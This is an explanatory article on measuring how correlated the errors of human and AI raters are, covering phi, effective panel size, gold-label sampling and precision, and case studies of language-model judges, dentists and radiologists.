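# Estimating how correlated rater errors are, with gold labels, latent-class models and expert panels

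## What does it mean for raters' errors to be correlated?

An organisation that needs a large set of labelled examples usually asks several raters to label each one. A rater here is any person or AI model that assigns a label to an item, such as a radiologist reading a scan, a paid online worker marking a comment as abusive or harmless, or a language model picking the better of two chatbot answers. The organisation then merges the votes on each item into one label, most simply by taking the majority, and uses that label to train or grade a machine-learning model. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageNet, an image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, has about 14 million annotations by some 25,000 online workers. It also reports that developers of large language models use the same kind of labels to fit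 their models to human preferences.

Paying for several votes on each item makes sense because raters' mistakes can cancel out. But if two raters tend to go wrong on the same items, their errors are correlated, so fewer of their mistakes cancel and the second vote adds less than it appears to.

### What a majority vote removes and what it keeps

Suppose each rater answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 90% of items, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of five is wrong only when at least three raters err on the same item. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues calculate in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?* that the majority is right 99.1% of the time with five such raters and 99.9% with nine. Nine raters who are each right only 60% of the time still reach 73.3% together. The French mathematician Condorcet concluded in 1785 that if voters are independent, equally competent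 and better than chance, the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such votes to tosses of a single coin biased towards the truth.

If the same misleading instruction makes all five raters fail on the same 10% of items, the majority vote is also wrong on 10% of items, just as a single rater would be. Adding more raters with the same instruction doesn't lower that error rate.

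Raters' errors can be correlated even if the raters don't copy each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against inferring statistical independence from a secret ballot, because voters are still influenced by the same evidence, concepts and methods, and even the same noise or heat in the room. For AI judges, *JABER* (2026), a proposal for checking the quality of labels that humans and AI models produce together, lists shared model families, training data, prompts and evaluation criteria as common causes. Errors can also coincide because an item is hard for everybody, even if no rater is biased.

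Ignoring the dependence between raters' errors can waste money and, worse, lead to a worse choice of label. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) starts from three language models, two of which tend to repeat each other's mistakes because they share much of their training data and their prompt templates. It then constructs a three-judge case in which a rule that treats the judges as independent picks the opposite label from the best possible rule. This happens even with the correct error rates for every judge, solely because the rule counts related votes as separate evidence.

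### Conditional independence

The votes of any two competent raters are related because both follow the truth. If one worker marks a comment as abusive, the comment probably is abusive, so the next worker will probably mark it too. This kind of dependence is not a problem, but it means that independence needs a careful definition.

The useful notion is conditional independence: given an item's true label, one rater's vote carries no information about another's. In symbols, for raters A and B and true label y,

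P(A votes a and B votes b | y) = P(A votes a | y) × P(B votes b | y).

Among comments that really are abusive, then, learning that A missed one doesn't change B's chance of missing it. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that this is the key assumption of the 1979 Dawid-Skene model, a standard way to estimate each rater's error rates from the votes alone. The assumption is still a normal starting point. For example, *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) adopts it in setting up the problem.

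If correlation isn't calculated given the true label, accuracy can be mistaken for correlated error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examines language models that judge the same answers repeatedly, accepting or rejecting each one. An accurate model nearly always accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones, so its repeated votes look strongly dependent when the two kinds of answer are pooled. Two models that reason by default seemed to have much more correlated votes than the rest, but the difference disappeared when the correlation was calculated separately for correct and incorrect answers.

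### Joint error rate and phi

To measure dependence between errors, an analyst first marks each vote right or wrong. This requires a gold label for each item, which the analyst treats as the truth even though it can be wrong. The results for two raters then fit in a table with four cells. The table below covers 1,000 items on which raters A and B are each wrong 10% of the time. The main numbers are for moderately correlated errors, and the numbers in brackets are what independence would produce.

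| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 828 (810) | 72 (90) | 900 |
| A wrong | 72 (90) | 28 (10) | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The joint error rate is the share of items on which both raters are wrong. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, but in the table it is 2.8%.

The error correlation, phi, is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two raters' wrong-or-right indicators. With error rates e_A and e_B and joint error rate j,

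phi = (j − e_A e_B) / √[e_A(1 − e_A) e_B(1 − e_B)].

For the table, the coefficient is (0.028 − 0.010) / 0.09 = 0.2. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, give the same coefficient in terms of the four counts and call the joint error rate the "double-fault" measure.

When errors are rare, even a small correlation (phi) makes shared errors much more common than they would be by chance. Here phi is only 0.2, but in the row where A is wrong, B is also wrong on 28 of the 100 items, compared with 10 if their errors were independent.

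The joint error rate reflects the damage more directly than phi does, since it is the share of items on which two votes push the label the wrong way. But it also rises when raters are less accurate, even if their errors are independent. Two independent raters with 20% error rates are both wrong on 4% of items, more than the correlated pair above. Phi adjusts for the error rates, but imperfectly. If A errs on 10% of items and B on 30%, phi is only about 0.51 even when B is wrong on every item that A gets wrong. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows the same kind of limit for a closely related measure, which can reach its full range only when raters are equally accurate. A low phi between a strong rater and a weak one may therefore mostly reflect their difference in accuracy.

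Phi computed over all items can be positive even when conditional independence holds, so an analyst who wants to test that assumption has to compute phi separately within each true class. Suppose half of the items are truly positive, and two raters each miss 20% of the positives but never err on a negative. Each has an overall error rate of 10%. If their misses are independent among the positives, conditional independence holds exactly. Both raters then miss 4% of the positives, which is 2% of all items, and phi over all items is about 0.11.

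### Why agreement is a poor substitute

Agreement between raters is much easier to observe than error correlation because it requires no gold labels, but accurate raters often agree simply because they are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of items. On yes-or-no questions they will agree on 82%, because they also give the same answer on the 1% where both are wrong.

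Raising phi to 0.2, as in the table, nearly triples the joint errors but raises agreement by only 3.6 percentage points, to 85.6%. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) derives that, in general, the rate at which two raters are both right or both wrong, minus the rate expected under independence, equals twice the covariance of their error indicators. Calculating error correlation from agreement therefore requires the raters' accuracies, which cannot be read directly from the votes.

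A panel with more correlated errors can have lower raw agreement. Two raters with 70% accuracy and a phi of 0.5 between their errors agree on 79% of yes-or-no items, while two independent raters with 90% accuracy agree on 82%. The correlated raters are both wrong on 19.5% of items.

Agreement between raters becomes informative when there are reference labels to compare it with. If imperfect raters make independent errors and each does better than chance on a yes-or-no question, they should match the truth more often than they match each other. In the example, they match the truth 90% of the time and each other 82% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found instead that AI judges grading against written criteria agreed with one another more than with the reference labels. This held across vendors and across two kinds of judge. Correlated errors produce this pattern,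 and the paper reports that the judges' errors were correlated. Possible causes include overly literal reading by every judge, unstated conventions, shared training, a reluctance to award top grades and, in some cases, disagreement among the raters behind the reference labels. The paper's data could not tell these apart.

### The effective number of raters

Phi measures how correlated two raters' errors are. For a whole panel, a common summary is the effective number of raters, which is the number of independent raters whose average error would vary as much as the panel's.

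Take k raters with the same error rate e, and for each item compute the share of them who are wrong. Over many items this share averages e however many raters there are. What changes is its spread. With independent raters the share stays near e, and a majority seldom errs on the same item. With correlated raters it swings between nobody wrong and everybody wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a short derivation for repeated attempts by an AI model, and it carries over directly. Each rater's indicator has variance e(1 − e), and each pair adds covariance of phi × e(1 − e), so the variance of the share is

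e(1 − e) × [1 + (k − 1) × phi] / k.

For n independent raters it would be e(1 − e) / n. Setting the two equal, and using the mean phi over all pairs, gives

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1) × mean phi].

As k grows, this approaches 1 / mean phi and never passes it.

| Mean phi | 3 raters | 5 raters | 9 raters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
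| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that, for numerical estimates, a set of dependent sources is as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, and found the upper bounds on that number "remarkably low".

The effective number of independent raters is low for language models too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items. Each item's gold label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. Mean phi was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same mean phi could raise that to at most about 2.6. Panels of five were worth 1.96 on average. When all nine judges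 agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

The formula treats all pairs of raters as equally correlated, and its ceiling depends on that assumption. If four raters form two pairs, with identical errors within each pair and uncorrelated errors between pairs, mean phi is one third. The formula correctly gives an effective number of 2, but its ceiling of 3 does not apply. Adding more copies of the same raters leaves the effective number at 2, while adding two independent raters raises it to 3.6. A ceiling applies to adding raters like those already on the panel. In Kohli's panel, phi ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 between pairs, though a calculation that does not assume similar pairs gave almost the same answer, 2.16.

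More seriously, the effective number concerns the variance of an average, and a majority vote is not an average. Kuncheva and colleagues listed every way in which three classifiers could each get six of ten items right. Three of the resulting panels have identical tables for every pair of raters, with a phi of 0.17, and so an identical effective number of 2.25:

| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority accuracy |
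|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 2 items | 6 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| Panel 2 | 3 items | 3 | 3 | 1 | 60% |
| Panel 3 | 4 items | 0 | 6 | 0 | 40% |

Panel 1 uses its correct votes efficiently, getting six items right by two votes to one. Panel 3 gets six items wrong by the same margin. The majority vote of independent raters with the same accuracy would be right 64.8% of the time, so one panel with positively correlated errors does better than independent raters would, and another does much worse than a single rater.

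Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculated that three jurors who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, can have a majority accuracy anywhere from 70% to 90%. If their votes were independent, the majority would be right 84.4% of the time. Pairwise correlations don't describe how errors coincide in groups of three or more. A complete description of nine raters needs their nine accuracies and 502 correlation coefficients, of which only 36 are pairwise.

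These are extremes, and real panels need not be near them. But an analyst who cares about the majority label has to measure its accuracy separately. Kohli did this and found that the panel was barely more accurate than its best single member (72.0% versus 71.8%). In a simulation where the judges had the same error patterns but voted independently, the panel's accuracy was about 94%.

### When there are more than two possible labels

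If two raters are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they have given the same answer, but with three or more classes they can give different wrong answers. Phi doesn't distinguish between wrong answers that match and wrong answers that differ, as Goel and colleagues note in comparing measures of similarity. The difference matters a lot for the combined label, because a modest number of right votes can beat wrong votes scattered across several options but may lose to wrong votes for a single option.

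It also helps to report how often two raters give the same answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, computed this for 71 language models on four-option questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked wrong options at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% for models answering legal questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of its 15 models was correct, but their majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

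### Redesigning the pipeline, and checking the result

A decorrelating design is a change to a labelling pipeline meant to make raters' errors more independent. Typical designs include hiding other raters' votes, recruiting from separate pools, varying the instructions, and drawing AI judges from different model families. Each addresses a particular common cause of error and leaves the others in place. Hiding votes, for example, stops raters from copying each other but does not fix an ambiguous guideline that they have all read. A plausible design may also have little effect. In Kohli's panel, rewording the prompt changed the effective number from 2.18 to 2.17, and phi averaged 0.39 between judges from different families, compared with about 0.44 within a family.

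Gold labels, latent-class models and held-out expert panels can all provide evidence about whether errors have become more independent. Gold labels allow the direct calculation above, but they have to be obtained, and some may be wrong. Latent-class models don't need gold labels. They explain the pattern of votes by an unobserved class for each item, usually interpreted as the truth, and use this to estimate the error rates. However, they require an assumption about how raters depend on one another, usually conditional independence, which is the property in doubt. A held-out expert panel labels a sample of items without taking part in the pipeline or seeing its votes. Its labels can serve as gold labels, although experts who share a textbook or a misconception with the raters may make some of the same mistakes.

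## How do gold labels measure the correlation?

With gold labels, measuring error correlation mostly means counting how often two raters are wrong on the same item. The hard parts are choosing the items properly and collecting enough shared errors.

### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of the items that the pipeline has to label.
2. Have every rater label every item in the sample without seeing the other votes.
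3. Get a gold label for each item from a source that doesn't depend on those votes.
4. Score each vote as 1 if it differs from the gold label and 0 if it matches. This gives a table with one row per item and one column per rater.
5. Compute phi for each pair of raters from their error rates and joint error rate in the sample.
6. Average phi over all pairs (nine raters form 36) and convert the mean into an effective number of raters.
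7. Resample the items to get a confidence interval.

The last step is to compute a confidence interval with the bootstrap, which *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* recommends for a measure closely related to phi. From a table of 500 items, a computer draws 500 rows at random with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes every phi and the mean, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Each row has to keep all its votes, because drawing votes separately would break up the shared errors. The interval accounts only for chance in which items were sampled. Kohli notes that a different panel of judges might give a different answer.

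With human raters, the order of the items can affect step 2. People may make more mistakes when they are tired, so if everyone sees the items in the same order, their errors can coincide near the end merely because of fatigue. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) recommends shuffling the items separately for each person.

To test conditional independence, the analyst repeats steps 5 to 7 within each true class. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) did this for one class. It had 15 language models judge claims and analyzed only the false ones, so the only possible error was to accept a claim. After adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes, the average error correlation between two models was 0.25, and both models accepted 13.3% of the false claims.

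Phi is also reported as a fraction of its highest possible value, because unequal error rates keep that value below 1. For raters with error rates of 10% and 5%, the maximum is about 0.69, so a phi of 0.3 would be about 44% of it.

### Why the votes must not choose the items

Having experts label only the items where raters disagree ruins the estimate. Take the earlier table of 1,000 yes-or-no items, with 10% error rates and a phi of 0.2. The two raters disagree on 144 items, and exactly one of them is wrong on each, so gold labels for those items alone will always give a phi of −1. Keeping every item on which at least one rater erred leaves 172 items and still gives a phi of −0.72.

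A milder form of the problem arises when the judges' votes help to set the gold labels. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven language models, each with three prompts, check stated product attributes such as colour against the text of 12,726 product listings. The 21 judge configurations had a mean error correlation of 0.36, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent raters. Experts set the gold label only for the 1,416 products on which the majority of judges disagreed with the label from the algorithm that generated the data. For the other 11,310, the researchers accepted the label that the algorithm and the majority shared. If that label was wrong, the scoring counts the majority as right and any judge that answered correctly as wrong. An annotator who checked 400 of the accepted labels overturned 12, so this happened only occasionally.

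### Why raters need items in common

We can compute a pair's phi only from items that both raters labelled. Language models can easily label the whole sample, but crowdsourcing platforms usually send each item to a few workers from a large pool.

Suppose 200 workers share 10,000 items, with three randomly chosen workers on each. Two workers then have 1.5 items in common on average. With 10% error rates and a phi of 0.2, they would need about 36 common items before the analyst could expect one joint error, so phi will be undefined or meaningless for most pairs.

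The analyst can still estimate an average for the whole workforce by pooling pairs of votes. Three votes on an item form three pairs, so 500 gold items supply 1,500 pairs and, at the same rates, about 42 joint errors. Comparing the pooled joint error rate with the square of the average error rate gives a usable mean phi, provided that workers are assigned to items at random. Without random assignment, the pooled phi can be positive even when all errors are independent. For example, it is about 0.08 if half of the items go to workers with 5% error rates and half to workers with 25%. The average can also be low even when a small group of workers copy from one another.

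Large datasets can have the same weakness. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* covers 83,265 sets of mammograms, which 11 readers examined in varying pairs. Some pairs shared 4,573 cases and others only 118. Agreement within pairs ranged from 0.21 to 0.96 and varied more among pairs with few shared cases. Screening found 8.6 cancers per 1,000 cases, so the pair with 118 cases would have seen about one cancer, too few to estimate how often both readers miss the same cancer.

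The simplest remedy is to mix the same gold items into every worker's normal queue. This requires extra votes, but every pair of workers then labels the whole gold set.

### How precise is one pair's phi?

If two raters each have a 10% error rate and their errors have a phi of 0.2, the expected number of joint errors in 500 gold items is 14, compared with 5 if the errors were independent. The estimate therefore depends on distinguishing between two small counts.

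The number of joint errors varies across samples with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.028 × 0.972), or about 3.7. With the error rates held fixed, each additional joint error raises phi by 1 / (500 × 0.09), or 0.022. If the analyst knew the error rates exactly, the standard error of phi would therefore be about 0.08.

In practice the analyst estimates the error rates from the same items, and this helps a little. A sample with unusually many joint errors also tends to have more errors by each rater, so the formula subtracts a larger overlap due to chance. To include this effect, rescale each rater's error indicator to have mean 0 and variance 1. At a 10% error rate, a wrong vote becomes 3 and a right vote becomes −1/3. If z_A and z_B are the rescaled values for one item, the influence of that item on the estimate is

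d = z_A z_B − (phi / 2) × (z_A² + z_B²),

and in a large sample the standard error is √(average of d² / n).

| Outcome | Share of items | d | Share × d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 2.8% | 7.20 | 1.45 |
| One wrong | 14.4% | −1.91 | 0.53 |
| Both right | 82.8% | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The last column adds up to 1.98, so the standard error is √(1.98 / 500), or 0.063. Items on which both raters are wrong make up less than 3% of the sample but contribute 73% of the variance. The usual formula for correlations between normally distributed measurements, (1 − phi²) / √n, gives 0.043, about a third too small.

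A standard error of 0.063 gives a wide 95% interval for the mean phi, from about 0.08 to 0.32. A panel of nine raters would have 5.5 effective raters if the mean phi were 0.08, but only 2.5 if it were 0.32.

The analyst needs more gold items when the raters are more accurate. In the table below, phi is fixed at 0.2 and both raters have the same error rate.

| Error rate of each rater | Expected joint errors in 500 items | Standard error with 500 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.03 |
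|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 0.12 | 8,600 |
| 5% | 6 | 0.08 | 3,800 |
| 10% | 14 | 0.06 | 2,200 |
| 30% | 66 | 0.05 | 1,200 |

The first row is optimistic because the calculation assumes a large sample, and two joint errors are too few for that assumption to hold. About one sample in nine would contain no joint errors.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* found in simulations that small samples also bias its measure downwards when raters are very accurate or very inaccurate. If a resample contains no errors by one rater, the measure is zero whatever the other rater did, and phi is undefined. The paper suggests at least 1,000 items per rater and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%. That is sensible for a laboratory experiment, where the researcher can make the task harder, but it doesn't suit a pipeline with 98% accurate raters, because phi on artificially hard items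 may differ from phi on the items that matter.

The paper also suggests picturing phi, for two equally accurate raters, as the fraction of items on which B copies A's success or failure while working independently on the rest. With a phi of 0.2 and 10% error rates, B is wrong on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, of the items that A gets wrong, as in the original table. To plan a study, an analyst can simulate such pairs before buying gold labels and see how wide the interval will be.

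### Nine AI judges on 1,000 items

Kohli carried out nearly the whole procedure on the nine-judge panel described earlier, giving all nine judges the same prompt. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results describe models released in 2024 and 2025. The gold labels were the majority answers of 100 human annotators, so on ambiguous items they may reflect a popular reading rather than a fact. By those labels, the judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of items.

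The panel's effective number is 2.18, with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. This corresponds to a standard error of about 0.014 for mean phi, compared with roughly 0.03 for a typical single pair. Averaging the 36 pairs only about halved the standard error, whereas averaging 36 unrelated estimates would have cut it to a sixth, because every pair used the same items and each judge belonged to eight pairs. In smaller subsamples, the effective number stabilized at about 200 to 300 items. Accurate raters would need far more items, since they make fewer errors than these judges did.

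The correlation also appeared within each true class, so pooling the classes didn't create it. The effective number was 1.90 on items where one sentence followed from the other, 1.85 on contradictions and 2.40 on "neutral" items, which were neither.

Counting how many judges were wrong on each item shows the dependence without any coefficient. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If judges with the same accuracies had erred independently, these counts would have been about 29 and 0.04. Of those 51 items, 36 were in the third of items on which the human annotators disagreed most. The judges also shared a bias towards "contradiction". They mainly gave that answer, wrongly, on about half of the 51 items, although it was the gold label for only 16.5% of all items.

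All nine judges gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 items and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. A pipeline that sends a human only the items on which judges disagree would not have sent those 29.

The majority vote was right on 72% of items, compared with about 94% predicted for independent judges. To get that prediction, Kohli estimated how often each judge gave each answer for each gold label, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, then simulated nine independent votes from those rates 10,000 times per item. The 22-point gap has a 95% interval from 19.5 to 24.1 points.

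Kohli repeated the measurement on a second collection of sentence pairs and on a task in which the judges picked the better of two hypotheses.

| | First sentence pairs | Second sentence pairs | Two hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean phi | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
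| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective number of ten simulated humans | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

The effective number hardly changes across the three tasks, but the loss of accuracy falls from 22 points to under 8. Correlated errors lower the majority vote's accuracy less when there are fewer errors. On the second and third tasks, the best judge alone was more accurate than the majority vote, though using it would have required knowing which judge was best.

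### Shared wrong answers across hundreds of models

Nine judges are a small sample of the available models. Kim and colleagues covered many more by reusing answers from public leaderboards. Leaderboards suit this purpose because every model answers the same questions and the correct answers are known.

Besides the 71 models on four-option questions, they compared 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average. Picking wrong options at random would give 12.7%, and every pair agreed more often than that.

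This statistic covers only the questions on which both models fail and doesn't measure how common those questions are, so it can't be converted into an effective number of raters. Two models could fail on unrelated sets of questions and still choose the same tempting wrong option when both fail. Some of the agreement beyond what random choice would produce probably comes from wrong options that would attract almost anyone.

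The large sample does allow researchers to compare pairs of models. In the 349-model data, sharing a company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. In both leaderboards, more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models, and an organisation that picked judges by brand would have counted them as separate opinions.

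In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. Since the ratings were numerical, they subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated these differences between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. This probably overstates the correlation between the models' own errors, because any mistake in the human rating affects both differences.

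### Do human raters do better?

Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be equivalent to 5.79 independent ones on the first task, and suggested that the lack of independence is specific to language models. The evidence for this is weak because Kohli simulated the human votes, drawing ten labels at random for each item from the distribution of the 100 human labels.

Each vote from a simulated annotator of this kind is a fresh draw from the crowd's votes on that item, so the annotator has no consistent habits. If some real annotators misunderstood "neutral" in the same way and made the same mistake on item after item, the simulation would scatter their votes among all ten simulated annotators. The only remaining correlation comes from some items drawing more dissent than others. For example, if 10% of people dissent from the majority on half of the items and 40% on the other half, the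 simulated annotators have a phi of 0.12, and ten of them are worth 4.8 independent annotators, whatever habits the real annotators had.

The gold label for each item was the majority answer among the same 100 labels, so on a question with two options, a simulated annotator can never have more than a 50% chance of being wrong. If 80% of people make the same mistake, the simulation records an error rate of 20% and marks correct answers as wrong, including those from a language model.

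Real individuals' errors were more correlated in a study by Geirhos and colleagues, which compared people and image-recognition networks on altered pictures, such as objects with the texture of something else. Error consistency (which equals phi when both raters are equally accurate) averaged 0.33 between two people and was higher between networks. The human figure is much closer to Kohli's 0.39 for language models than to the 0.08 implied by the simulated humans. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, but the result still suggests that human errors can be far from independent.

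The most detailed human data on this question come from dentistry. Sixty-one dental scientists, dentists and students looked at 49 worn tooth surfaces and judged whether the dentine, the layer beneath the enamel, was exposed. After all the ratings were in, laboratory examination of the tissue determined the correct answers, so the gold labels did not depend on anyone's vote or visual impression.

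In *Understanding the Influence of Patient Factors on Accuracy and Decision-Making* (Vach, Schlueter and colleagues, 2023), raters recognised exposed dentine 64.5% of the time. The share of raters who were right about a surface ranged from less than 10% to nearly 100% across the study. If their errors had been independent and equally likely on every exposed surface, that share would have been between about 52% and 77% on nearly all exposed surfaces. All the raters saw the teeth in the same order, but the order had no visible relation to accuracy, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

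Some surfaces were evidently harder than others, but different groups of raters also misjudged different surfaces. Vach, Ganss and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying clusters of raters with a common notion*, searched the same data for groups of raters who gave very similar ratings. They found four, with 15, 5, 5 and 6 members, and compared each group's ratings with the laboratory results. On one surface with exposed dentine, all 25 members of the first three groups were right and all six in the fourth were wrong. On another, all five members of the third group were wrong, while at least 80% of each other group was right. A three-person panel drawn from the fourth group would have been unanimously wrong on at least seven surfaces.

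The fourth group seems to have shared a threshold. Its members judged dentine to be exposed on only 47% of surfaces, when the true figure was about 90%, and their ratings followed the tooth's background colour more closely than the other groups' did. Job titles would not have revealed these groups, because the largest and most accurate one had five students, five specialists and five other dentists.

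The groups look somewhat tighter than they are because they came from a search for similar raters among an enormous number of possible subsets. The researchers say it is hard to judge whether the result exceeds chance. Only five surfaces had unexposed dentine, so the study also provides little evidence about shared false alarms. With 49 items, the standard error of phi for any one pair would be about 0.14. The strength of the data is that many raters judged each item, which makes it easy to see when they failed collectively on a particular surface.

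Tao, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *Radiomic analysis of cohort-specific diagnostic errors in reading dense mammograms*, clustered radiologists by their errors to find and remove outliers. They used readings of 60 cases by 20 radiologists from China and 16 from Australia. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and two years of negative screening had confirmed the normal cases. The researchers coded each response as 1 if false and 0 if correct, and clustered the readers separately for false alarms and missed cancers. They removed six of the Chinese readers and two of the Australians for false alarms, but nobody for missed cancers. A reader can be an outlier in one kind of error and not in the other, which a single phi over all items would not show.

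## Do errors coincide because items are hard or because raters share a bias?

Some surfaces in the dental study were misjudged by nearly every rater, and others by only one group. Phi reflects both kinds of shared error, so a high phi alone does not establish a shared bias.

### How difficulty alone makes errors coincide

The standard analysis comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority of their outputs, in the hope that the programs will fail on different inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again because language models have made them cheap to produce. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) analyzes the case where the teams work independently but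 some inputs are harder than others. Its argument applies equally well to raters and items.

Give each item an error probability, theta, which is the share of all the raters one might have hired who would get it wrong. Now pick two raters at random. On any one item they err independently, so both are wrong with probability theta × theta. Over all items, the joint error rate is the average of theta squared. By the definition of variance, that equals

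P(both wrong) = E[theta]² + Var(theta).

The first term is the joint error rate that independence would produce. The second can't be negative, so differences in difficulty can only add joint errors. Dividing the extra term by the variance of a single rater's errors gives

phi = Var(theta) / (E[theta] × (1 − E[theta])).

Suppose raters A and B each err on 2% of the items in one half of a dataset and 18% in the other half, and their errors are independent within each half. The average error rate is 10%, and each item's error rate, theta, is 8 percentage points from it, so the variance of theta is 0.08², or 0.0064. Both raters are wrong on 1.64% of items, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent across the whole dataset. Phi, the correlation between their errors, is 0.0064 / 0.09, or about 0.07. The errors are correlated without any shared bias because when A makes a mistake,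 there is a 90% chance that the item came from the hard half, and this raises B's chance of being wrong from 10% to 16.4%.

The correlation grows as the same number of errors falls on fewer items. In each row below, the average error rate is 10%.

| Error probability of the items | Both of two raters wrong | Phi | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every item | 1.0% | 0 | 0.9% |
| 2% on half, 18% on half | 1.6% | 0.07 | 2.2% |
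| 5% on nine tenths, 55% on one tenth | 3.3% | 0.25 | 6.0% |
| 0% on nine tenths, 100% on one tenth | 10.0% | 1 | 10.0% |

Errors are independent only in the first row. Eckhardt and Lee proved that independence requires theta to be the same on every item, apart from items that never come up, and thought this unlikely in most applications. A low error rate doesn't make errors independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which programs fail on only 0.58% of inputs, but all the failures fall on the same 1% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.37% of inputs, about a hundred times the rate expected if they failed independently, giving a phi of 0.64.

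In the third row of the table, enlarging the panel eventually makes the majority less accurate. A majority of three raters is wrong on 6.4% of items, a majority of five on 6.0% and a majority of seven on 6.1%, and the figure then climbs towards 10%. On the hardest tenth of items, most raters in the population are wrong, so a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer. Eckhardt and Lee constructed similar cases, in which an intermediate number of programs is best. In the second row, the majority's error rate falls towards zero as the panel grows, because on every item most raters are right.

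This result also shows how the Dawid-Skene model's assumption of conditional independence can fail. The model assumes that raters are independent once we know an item's *true label*. Eckhardt and Lee's raters are independent once we know which *item* they are judging, but knowing only the label is not enough if some abusive comments are harder to recognise than others.

In this model, though, theta is high, and an item counts as difficult, whenever most of these raters would get it wrong, whatever the reason. A blurred photograph has a high theta, and so does a clear photograph that everyone misjudges because of the same bad instruction. Littlewood and colleagues state explicitly that, in software, the difficulty of an input depends on the process teams use to write the programs. To separate hard items from a shared bias, an analyst therefore needs a measure of difficulty from outside this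 group of raters.

### Raters with different hard items

Eckhardt and Lee draw both raters from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed for two. Suppose A and B work by different methods, so that the same item has error probability theta_A under one method and theta_B under the other. The two raters still err independently on any one item, and averaging over items gives

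P(both wrong) = E[theta_A] × E[theta_B] + Cov(theta_A, theta_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If each of two methods has a 2% error rate on half of the items and 18% on the rest, the covariance depends on how much their hard halves overlap.

| Items that are hard for B | Both wrong | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| The same half as for A | 1.64% | 0.07 |
| Half of A's hard items and half of A's easy ones | 1.00% | 0 |
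| The half that A finds easy | 0.36% | −0.07 |

In theory, raters who find different things difficult can do as well as independent raters, or even better, which is the case for decorrelating by design. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes the single population as the worst case. More exactly, the joint error rate of a mixed pair is never higher than the average of the rates for a pair of A raters and a pair of B raters.

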